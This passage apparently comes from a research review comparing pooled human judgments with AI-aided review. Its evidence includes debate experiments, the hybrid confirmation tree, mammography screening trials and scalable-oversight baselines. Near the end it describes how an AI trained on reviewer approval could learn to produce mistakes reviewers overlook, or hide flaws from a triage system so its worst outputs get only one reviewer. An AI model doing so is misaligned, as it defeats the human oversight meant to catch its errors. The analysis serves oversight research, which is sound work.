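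Requiring panels of three to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion helped when the researchers mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and gave them different personas. In mixed panels of seven, the judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. The experiment doesn't show whether the mix of models or the personas caused the improvement, and the researchers did not test voting by mixed panels.

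A model instructed to hold a false belief may behave differently from a person who is mistaken. Among single human judges who started with a false belief, debate raised accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among single Claude judges assigned a false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, and they acknowledge that the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. Without an assigned belief, Claude's accuracy fell from 85.3% before a debate to 78.9% afterwards, which was not quite statistically significant.

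### Medical judgments with both conditions

Two medical studies also compared pooled judgments with and without a computer aid. Neither involved checking a language model's output, but one has a cleaner design than the fact-checking study. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans at a large teaching hospital in China. Their two experiments involved 576 people. In the first, they randomly assigned people to get AI help during training, during the diagnostic task, during both or not at all.

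| When novices had AI help | One novice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| During the task | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| During training and the task | 81.3% | 88.8% |

One novice with AI help during the task was five points more accurate than a vote among unaided novices. Voting raised the unaided novices' accuracy by less than three points. If their mistakes had been independent, a vote of three would have reached about 76%, the same as one novice with the AI. The aid therefore outperformed pooling because the unaided novices shared mistakes.

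Voting added about seven points among novices who had the AI during the task, more than twice as much as among unaided novices. He and colleagues found that aided novices' mistakes were less alike. The AI could estimate the chance of cancer and highlight the parts of the scan behind its estimate, which might have prevented some common beginner mistakes. Help during training improved individual accuracy further but led to more shared mistakes than help during the task.

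In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed diagnoses by experienced British general practitioners, 260 who had read written cases and 30 who had examined actors playing patients. For some diagnoses, the doctor had seen a computer-generated list of possible causes before asking any questions. The researchers formed groups of three to nine doctors after the fact and took each group's most common diagnosis.

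Groups were more accurate than the average single doctor both with and without the list, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Accuracy was highest when the researchers pooled diagnoses from doctors who had seen the list early. Pooling also did better than following the most confident doctor, which improved accuracy only for the written cases, or the most senior one, which generally lowered it.

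Unlike a verdict, a list of possible causes gives doctors more options to consider without telling them which to choose. This may be why pooling still worked well. The wrong votes could also scatter across many diseases, as in the earlier research on diagnosis.

### When an aid creates shared mistakes

Pooling the judgments of aided reviewers is worthwhile only if the aid doesn't lead most of them to the same wrong answer. The full fact-checking report caused this problem, but fact-checking evidence without a verdict and the AI that read scans did not.

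An AI's explanation can also turn a correct majority into an incorrect one. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) asked people to judge five health-related statements before and after they saw an AI's fact-check. Most people were initially right about three. After reading plausible but wrong explanations, the majority was wrong about all three. Explanations that were thin or visibly inconsistent changed one majority, and true-or-false verdicts without an explanation changed none. Five statements are too few to estimate how often wrong explanations mislead a majority.

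In other cases, only a minority follow bad advice, and a majority vote can remove the mistake. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) had 29 people search pathology images for a particular type of cell, first alone and then with an AI. When the AI made a false detection, more people agreed with it than had made the same mistake alone, but usually still less than half of the group. Voting among people using the AI therefore reduced over-reliance. It also reduced under-reliance, because people who kept their own false detections against the AI's advice were usually outvoted.

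How well a vote protects against bad advice depends on how many people each wrong answer persuades. Suppose the AI is wrong and each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of accepting its answer. A majority of five will accept it 16% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority will accept it 84% of the time, and adding reviewers will raise that figure. An AI that has learned to win reviewers' approval is likely to make more mistakes that persuade most reviewers. A developer can avoid this risk by collecting people's judgments before they see the AI's and then combining the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that this method improved accuracy.

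## AI as adviser or as an independent vote

The method in *Beyond AI advice* is called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI help and breaks the tie.

This is a majority vote of two people and one AI that stops as soon as the result is certain. Suppose a reviewer marks the sentence about algae as accurate. If the AI does the same, "accurate" has two of the three votes, and a second reviewer couldn't change the outcome. If the AI marks it as inaccurate, the second reviewer breaks the tie.

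### Ten comparisons with advice

The researchers tested this hybrid vote on ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. For every case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of unaided people. They then compared the results with the judgments of people who had seen the AI's answer as advice.

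The hybrid vote was more accurate than the advised person in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers did not test a second advised person as a tie-breaker, so some of the gain may come from the extra labor.

Whether the hybrid vote beat advice depended on the tie-breaker's accuracy. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the researchers sorted those people into thirds by accuracy. The hybrid vote did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, and 6 to 17 points better when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third. A company short of specialists could therefore have generalists judge every case first and save the specialists for disputes.

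### How each method settles a disagreement

People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in more than half of those. The two methods resolve these disagreements differently.

| When the person and the AI disagree | Advised person ends up right | Independent tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from bad advice, but they also ignored most of the good advice. Tie-breakers had no first answer to defend and didn't know what the AI had said, so they agreed with a correct AI about twice as often as advised people did.

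The hybrid vote was therefore 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If these two differences stayed the same, the hybrid vote would be more accurate than advice with any AI that is right more than about 53% of the time. But a developer who cares most about catching an AI's rare, harmful mistakes might prefer advice, since advised people caught more of the AI's errors.

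### The two formulas

*Beyond AI advice* also gives a formula for each method. In these formulas, p is the chance that an unaided person is right, m is the chance that the AI is right, h is the share of correct opposing advice that a person follows, and f is the share of wrong opposing advice that a person follows.

Hybrid vote = pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)mp

Advised person = pm + p(1 − m)(1 − f) + (1 − p)mh

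In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right, so to get the right answer, the tie-breaker must agree with the person (if the AI votes) or the person must reject the advice (if the AI advises). The third covers cases where only the AI is right, so the tie-breaker must agree with the AI or the person must accept the advice.

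Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors. When the AI disagrees with a person, the person switches to its answer 34% of the time if the AI is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. A person advised by the AI is then right 75.4% of the time. A majority vote of three unaided people is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority vote of two unaided people and the AI is right 82.6% of the time.

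The first person and the AI agree in 62% of cases, so the hybrid vote uses 1.38 people on average. An all-human vote that consults a third person only to break ties uses 2.42.

These figures assume that everyone's mistakes are independent, including the AI's. In the real data, though, the cases the AI got wrong tended to be hard for people too. Tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the two rates would be equal.

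To allow for this in the example, suppose people are right 76% of the time when the AI is right and 46% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is still 70%.

| Who decides | Independent mistakes | Shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided person | 70% | 70% |
| One advised person | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| Three unaided people, by vote | 78.4% | 77.2% |
| The AI alone | 80% | 80% |
| Hybrid vote | 82.6% | 79.6% |

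The hybrid vote still does better than advice or three unaided people, but it no longer beats the AI alone. The averages from the ten datasets are consistent with this. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse in 13%. Tie-breakers were right in 71% of the first group and 47% of the second, so they settled disputes correctly in about 21% of all cases. Accepting the AI's answer in every dispute would have done equally well without a second person.

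### Caution or poor judgment

*Beyond AI advice* uses signal detection theory to separate two reasons why advised people might do badly. They may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they may be too reluctant to take any. The ability to tell them apart is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h and f are the percentages of good and bad advice a person follows, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If the two percentages are equal, d′ is zero. Reluctance is c = −½[z(h) + z(f)], which is positive for people who tend to reject advice.

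The paper concludes that both reasons matter, but its average figures suggest that reluctance explains most of the gap between the two methods. Advised people followed 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63. In the same kinds of cases, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, for a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of −0.31. Tie-breakers were hardly better than advised people at telling when the AI was right, but they agreed with it far more often. This calculation is rough because it uses averages across datasets that differ widely.

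### Comparison with an all-human vote

An earlier paper by Berger and colleagues compared the hybrid vote with a majority vote of three unaided people, whereas *Beyond AI advice* includes no comparison with pooled unaided judgments. Across six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrests and geopolitical forecasts, the hybrid vote was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer people. It also did better than votes of 15 people.

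One reason is that the AI was more accurate than the average person in these datasets. Another is that in five of the six datasets, people's answers were more like each other's than like the AI's, so the AI's vote added more new information than another person's would have. Berger and colleagues set the AI's cut-off for a positive answer where it worked best for the hybrid vote, but the advantage remained when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others.

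Neither paper directly compares an advised person with a group of unaided people, but both use the same deepfake videos, so a rough estimate is possible. The hybrid vote beat a vote of three unaided people by 7.9 points in the earlier paper and one advised person by 4.6 points in the later one. This would put the advised person about three points ahead of the unaided vote. The real gap is probably smaller, and the unaided vote may even be ahead, because the earlier paper's choice of cut-off inflated the hybrid's result.

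Natali and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that groups of people did better than individuals with AI support. Those groups gained most from discussion with peers, so the result is not evidence about votes cast separately.

Berger and colleagues found that the AI alone was more accurate than the hybrid vote on all six of their datasets. They argue for keeping people involved because the law may require it, and because a person can be held accountable in a way that an AI can't. In AI oversight, another reason is that the voting AI may share blind spots with the AI whose output it is judging, so agreement between two copies of the same model would be little evidence that the output is correct.

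If people are much less accurate than the AI, an equal vote is less accurate than the AI alone. In the dataset of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. By the formula, the hybrid vote would be right about 69% of the time, because people hold two of the three votes.

Weighting votes by confidence can help, because people then overrule the AI mainly when their confidence is high and the AI's is low. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) found that, with this weighting, human-machine teams recognized objects in very noisy images more accurately than machine-only teams. The Google fact-checking study used a simpler version, in which people decided only when the AI's confidence was low.

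Adding human judgments to AI judgments can also improve accuracy on questions with many possible answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combining people and AI models gave the best results. When the AI models failed, people often knew the right diagnosis.

The hybrid vote also lets a developer decide which mistakes to avoid. If the AI objects to an output at the slightest doubt, almost every output needs two people to approve it. If it objects only when it is nearly certain, almost every rejection needs two people to object. Berger and colleagues found that moving the cut-off between these extremes could reduce both missed problems and false alarms compared with an all-human vote.

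### What the wider research tested

Most research on people working with AI has tested the AI as an adviser. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The human-AI combinations in the review performed worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, but because so few of them worked any other way, this is little evidence of how well independent votes would perform.

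That average combines gains and losses. Human-AI combinations did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers of AI outputs do. They did slightly better than either partner at creating content, but that gain could be due to chance.

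The 2024 review found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Having people and the AI handle different parts of the work was associated with better results on both of the review's measures. These results come from comparing different experiments, so other differences in design could explain them.

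People may need to learn when an explanation deserves trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten. Human–AI combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or AI alone when participants got explanations without this feedback, but 0.30 better when they got both, although the uncertainty range includes no gain.

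No experiment in the set randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the difference may have another cause. Developers could give reviewers feedback on a practice set with known answers, but what reviewers learn there about an AI's reliability may not carry over to harder tasks.

### How shared advice weakens a vote

Advice affects a group differently from an individual because everyone in the group receives the same advice. The formula for an advised person can show this. Suppose again that people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their initial mistakes are independent. Cautious people follow 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice, as in the ten datasets. Trusting people follow 80% of correct opposing advice and 70% of wrong opposing advice.

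| People voting | No advice | Cautious people with advice | Trusting people with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 87.7% | 81.2% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 91.4% | 80.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 80% |

People who trust the AI are the most accurate individually, but a vote among five unaided people is more accurate than a vote among any number of trusting people. When the AI is wrong, only 21% of trusting people are right, so a large crowd of them repeats its mistakes. Cautious people are still right 56% of the time in those cases, so a vote can correct the errors of those who are wrong. In this example, a large crowd starts to repeat the AI's mistakes when people give in to wrong advice more than about 29% of the time.

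Several experiments have measured this loss of variety. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but also made their choices more alike. People contributed less of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. When the researchers simulated groups from these data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Giving different people different advice reduced the problem.

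*Warning people about the risk of AI error* shows how mistakes can be concentrated on particular items. Participants classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Unaided people misclassified 4% of those images, while people with the AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been warned that it could make mistakes. If each person's choice were independent, a majority vote of five people would be wrong on about 24% of these images with the AI and no warning, and on fewer than one in a thousand without the AI.

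In a similar experiment, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making more of its errors after the researchers took it away. If the same reviewers do both aided and unaided work, their unaided votes may therefore not be independent of the AI.

In the lung cancer experiment, the main counterexample, He and colleagues counted how many of the other 83 novices in the same group also got a scan wrong when one novice did. The average was 47 without AI help and 26 with it. The drop is partly because the aided novices made fewer mistakes overall, but voting also helped them more than it helped the unaided ones.

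The novices were cautious about the AI's advice, which fits the table above. When the AI was wrong, they still gave the right diagnosis 67% of the time, so most votes could be correct. A hybrid vote might have needed fewer people. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans, and unaided novices were right 67.8% of the time. For a vote combining the two, the formula gives an accuracy of 82.3%, about the same as the vote of three aided novices (82.6%), but with an average of 1.38 people. The true accuracy would probably be lower, because the unaided novices shared many mistakes.

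Human advice can have a similar effect. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and found that two members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. People who received the same training but worked apart shared no extra mistakes. The teams may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that reviewers can safely learn the same method as long as they don't see the same answers.

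Consulting several AIs would not restore much variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to the human crowd on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

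### Labels and arguments

Most of the AIs in *Beyond AI advice* were classifiers, which output a label or a probability. One was a simple statistical model that predicted rearrests from age, charges and criminal history. A person who disagrees with a classifier's output has little to check it against. A debate or critique gives reasons and sometimes evidence, which might help people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

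The explanations in these datasets did not clearly do so. Four datasets had a total of 16 conditions with explanations, such as highlighted words in a review or marked regions of a skin lesion. The hybrid vote was more accurate in 11 of them, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from the fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were close to guessing. But a highlighted word is much less informative than a critique that explains why a line of code will fail.

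Only one dataset used a language model's written answers. In it, people judged 40 political headlines with or without fact-checks by ChatGPT. The hybrid vote scored three points higher than advice, with a margin of error from four points lower to ten points higher. ChatGPT often answered "unsure" about true headlines, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong votes. A working system could instead treat them as abstentions and leave the decision to people.

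Arguments probably move people more than labels do. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the changes in accuracy after consultancy imply that, if nobody switched away from the consultant's answer, people followed about 58% of correct opposing advice and 39% of wrong opposing advice. Both figures are much higher than the 34% and 20% for the ten datasets, but the resulting d′ of about 0.48 is only slightly higher. The arguments made people more willing to follow advice without making them much better at judging it. At those rates, a large group would usually be wrong whenever the consultant was. Debate reduces this danger by also giving people the opposing case.

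A hybrid vote is a poor choice when people lack the information they need. If people can only guess between two answers and the AI is right 80% of the time, the hybrid vote is right 65% of the time. People who judge a story they haven't read can do little better than guess.

A developer could combine the two approaches by showing reviewers the AI's evidence but not its verdict, and counting the verdict as a separate vote. The votes would not be fully independent, because the AI would have chosen what the reviewers saw.

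## Medical screening with two readers or with AI

Breast screening is the closest real-world test of an AI aid against pooled human judgment. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so studies of AI in European screening normally compare it with two people instead of one. These studies are also far larger than any in AI oversight, and biopsies show whether a suspicious finding was cancer.

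The question predates current AI. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, reviewed studies of earlier software that marked suspicious areas for a single radiologist. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, such software increased false alarms and costs so much that programmes could not justify using it.

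### How two readers reach one decision

When two readers disagree, there is no majority, so double reading needs another way to reach a decision. At Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. If both call it normal, the woman gets a negative result. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists, not necessarily the same ones, discuss the images and decide whether to recall her for more tests. In Germany, both original readers and a head radiologist take part in the discussion.

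In the first stage, one person's report is enough, as in the combined lists of bugs described earlier. The discussion then removes most of the false alarms. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader added about 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women screened. In a programme that finds about five per 1,000, a second reader would therefore increase the number of cancers found by roughly a tenth and about double the amount of reading.

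In some programmes, such as the one in the Skåne region of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. The two judgments are then not independent, so the pair may miss cancers that two radiologists working separately would have caught.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, conducted in Skåne, was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report results for 105,915 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, about 7% of the mammograms in this group.

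The AI also assisted the radiologists, who could see its score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after looking at the images themselves.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.1) | 5.0 (4.4 to 5.6) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
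| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. The difference in recalls was not statistically significant.

For most of the cancers, the trial compared two aided radiologists with two unaided ones, so it does not show that one aided radiologist did better than two unaided ones. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that 208 of the 244 cancers in the AI group were in mammograms with a score of 10, which two radiologists had read. The reduction in readings came from the other mammograms, nearly all of them normal. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, screening found six cancers.

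The trial is therefore good evidence that an AI can pick out the cases that should get a second reader. It is weaker evidence about the AI's advice, because every radiologist in the AI group had both the sorting and the advice. The trial also had no group in which a single radiologist worked without AI, and none in which two radiologists with AI assessed every woman.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, and expected high scores to make them more alert and low scores to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The radiologists were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them.

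The detection rate was 20% higher with AI than without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% higher over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the increase, since the confidence interval for the earlier figure ran from no gain to a 50% gain.

### Cancers that appeared later

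Some small cancers would never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them isn't always a benefit. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (95% interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 without it (1.42 to 2.15), or about 82 and 93 women respectively. The ratio was 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They narrowly did, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

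Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI (80.5%, or 338 of 420 cancers) than without it (73.8%, or 262 of 355). Each total is the number of cancers found at screening plus the number of interval cancers. Every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, even one that would never have caused harm.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found at a later stage. Some may be harmless, and the two groups of women may also have differed slightly by chance. Hernström and colleagues found three of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to spread, in each group, but they found 100 low-grade invasive cancers with AI and 67 without it.

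The extra problems that reviewers report with a critique model's help may also be minor, which can make the model's benefit hard to judge. In screening, researchers can at least wait two years and count what the readers missed.

### One radiologist and an AI

In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) report on ScreenTrustCAD, which tested an AI as an independent reader of mammograms from 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital. Two radiologists and the AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to the usual discussion between two radiologists.

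Because all three read the same mammograms, the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

| Who read the mammogram first | Cancers found | Compared with two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | |
| The AI alone | 246 | 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 4% more (0% to 9% more) |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 8% more (4% to 11% more) |

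Adding the AI to two radiologists found 19 more cancers, while adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the AI found only eight more. This fits the finding by Berger and colleagues that people's answers usually resemble each other's more than they resemble an AI's. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), one radiologist and the AI would have led to 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists, so the AI wasn't just flagging more women.

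Unlike the hybrid vote in the previous section, the reading rule here requires only one suspicious verdict to start a discussion, and people always make the final decision. Even "the AI alone" means that the AI chose the cases and two radiologists then decided which women to recall.

The paired design isolates the effect of the reading rule, because differences between groups of women can't affect the result. This makes the intervals much narrower than MASAI's, even with about half as many women. But Dembrower and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity, because they did not follow up the women whom nobody flagged. They also could not compare the women's later health under the different rules, because every woman went through the same process.

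The baseline of two radiologists also involved some AI. During the discussions, radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks for every case, including those that only a radiologist had flagged. If this helped them recognize cancers, the 250 is higher than two radiologists would have achieved without AI, and the AI's real advantage is larger. If low AI scores led them to dismiss real cancers, the advantage could be smaller.

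In a follow-up paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The radiologists may have been more selective about the AI's flags than about each other's, but the AI's flags may also have been more often correct.

### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

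PRAIM is the largest of the three studies, with 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, with or without AI, so the study tests whether an aid still helps once people's judgments are pooled. Eisemann and colleagues counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI software.

The software, made by Vara, tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. It also classed a small number as highly suspicious, but alerted the radiologist only if they had called one of these mammograms normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change the verdict or keep it.

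The alert appeared for 2,233 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their verdict for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the mammograms the AI had tagged as normal.

Overall, after adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 2.5% lower in the AI group, with an interval from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher. The adjustment changed both results substantially. In the raw data, the AI group had about 8% more cancers found and 16% more recalls.

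Radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some liked to use Vara's software to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switch to their usual program for the rest. This left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this, so they changed their analysis plan to give more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the AI's tag and who the readers were.

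Several other methods gave similar results. When the researchers tested a placebo intervention that should have had no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%, but the interval ranged from 10% lower to 12% higher. Still, researchers in an observational study can adjust only for the reasons for using AI that they know about. Vara employees were among the authors. PRAIM's strength is its range of radiologists, sites and equipment, whereas both Swedish studies took place at a single reading centre.

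The three studies gave the AI different jobs, which may explain why their estimates differ so much.

| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found, compared with two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Chose between one and two readers, and advised them | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two readers | 4% more |
| PRAIM | Advised one or both of two readers | 18% more |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined the two Swedish studies with a Korean one and found an average gain of 13% in cancers detected, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. It advises against using that figure because the studies addressed different questions. The Korean programme, for instance, uses only one radiologist per mammogram, so its study did not compare AI with pooled judgment.

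### Two-person checks elsewhere

Other kinds of medical imaging also use two readers, but the comparisons with AI are weaker. *AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* took its double readings from hospital reports written in 2019 and 2020. In 2024, the junior radiologists who had first read those scans read them again with an AI. By then they had at least three more years of experience, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of that experience. The same problem affected the earlier waves of the fact-checking study.

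*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* has a cleaner design, closer to ScreenTrustCAD's. It pairs each person's readings of eye photographs with either another person's or an AI's, and settles disagreements the same way in both cases. But it reuses old photographs from one hospital in Seoul, so the readings had no effect on patients.

The EU's AI Act requires a second person to check remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera footage to a database. Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

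The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists no changes to what Article 14 requires. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

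Under this rule, one reviewer's doubt is enough to stop, which is the reverse of the first stage of double reading, where one radiologist's suspicion is enough to continue. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, the pair will confirm only 4% of the false matches but reject 19% of the true ones. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since both reviewers see the same two faces, which the system matched because they look alike.

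### Why AI outputs are harder to screen

A hospital can test a screening AI against known outcomes before relying on it. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* calculated the effect of having an AI label the least suspicious 70% of mammograms as negative. The AI would have labelled as negative 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 34.5% of the interval cancers. With figures like these for several cut-offs, a programme can decide how many mammograms to leave to one reader. Developers rarely have known outcomes for the AI outputs they most need help with.

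An AI system's performance can change in a new setting, even when the correct answers are known. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, where it detected more cancers than the first reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its cut-off because the new mammograms differed from the old ones.

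Radiologists also learn from biopsies whether the women they recalled had cancer, while most reviewers of AI outputs don't get such feedback. Hernström and colleagues think this may have helped the radiologists learn when to trust the AI.

The biggest difference between screening and AI oversight is that an AI trained on reviewers' approval may learn to produce the mistakes they overlook. In screening, tumors do not change their appearance according to what radiologists tend to miss, and the AI is not rewarded for misleading them.

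MASAI's way of saving labor would be especially vulnerable to this. It worked because the AI gave high scores to most of the mammograms with cancer, so two radiologists read them. If a developer used an AI to decide which outputs need a second reviewer, and a model had learned to hide its flaws from that AI, only one person would review the model's worst outputs, and their low risk scores could falsely reassure that person.

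## Which baselines oversight papers report

The screening trials compared AI with two radiologists because European hospitals already use two. AI developers have no such standard practice, so researchers who test an oversight aid must choose their own baseline. Most have compared the aid with one unaided person. The few who have reported what several unaided people would achieve together disagree about whether that comparison matters.

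### Thirteen papers

The table below covers thirteen papers from 2022 to 2026. Twelve tested whether people judge better with a debate, a critique or an assistant. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 paper used AI judges, but is included because later studies of people used its baselines. The papers are well-known experiments and recent additions, not drawn from a systematic search, so the counts may not hold for the whole field. The table leaves out medical and code-review studies, which were not designed to test ways of overseeing AI.

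One of the thirteen papers, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), is new in this section. It has two rows in the table because it reports one experiment with critiques written by people and another with critiques written by AI models.

"AI alone" means the accuracy of the AI that provides the help. "Equal cost" means a comparison of aided judgments with a pool of unaided ones that took the same time, money or effort. "No" means no such result turned up, and a question mark means the paper has a similar figure that doesn't quite fit.

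| Paper | One unaided person | Unaided people, pooled | AI alone | Aided people, pooled | Equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Yes | Yes | No AI | Yes | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | No | No | No AI | No | No |
| Saunders and colleagues | Yes | No | ? | No | No |
| Bowman and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Michael and colleagues | ? | No | No | No | No |
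| Khan and colleagues | Yes | No | ? | Yes | No |
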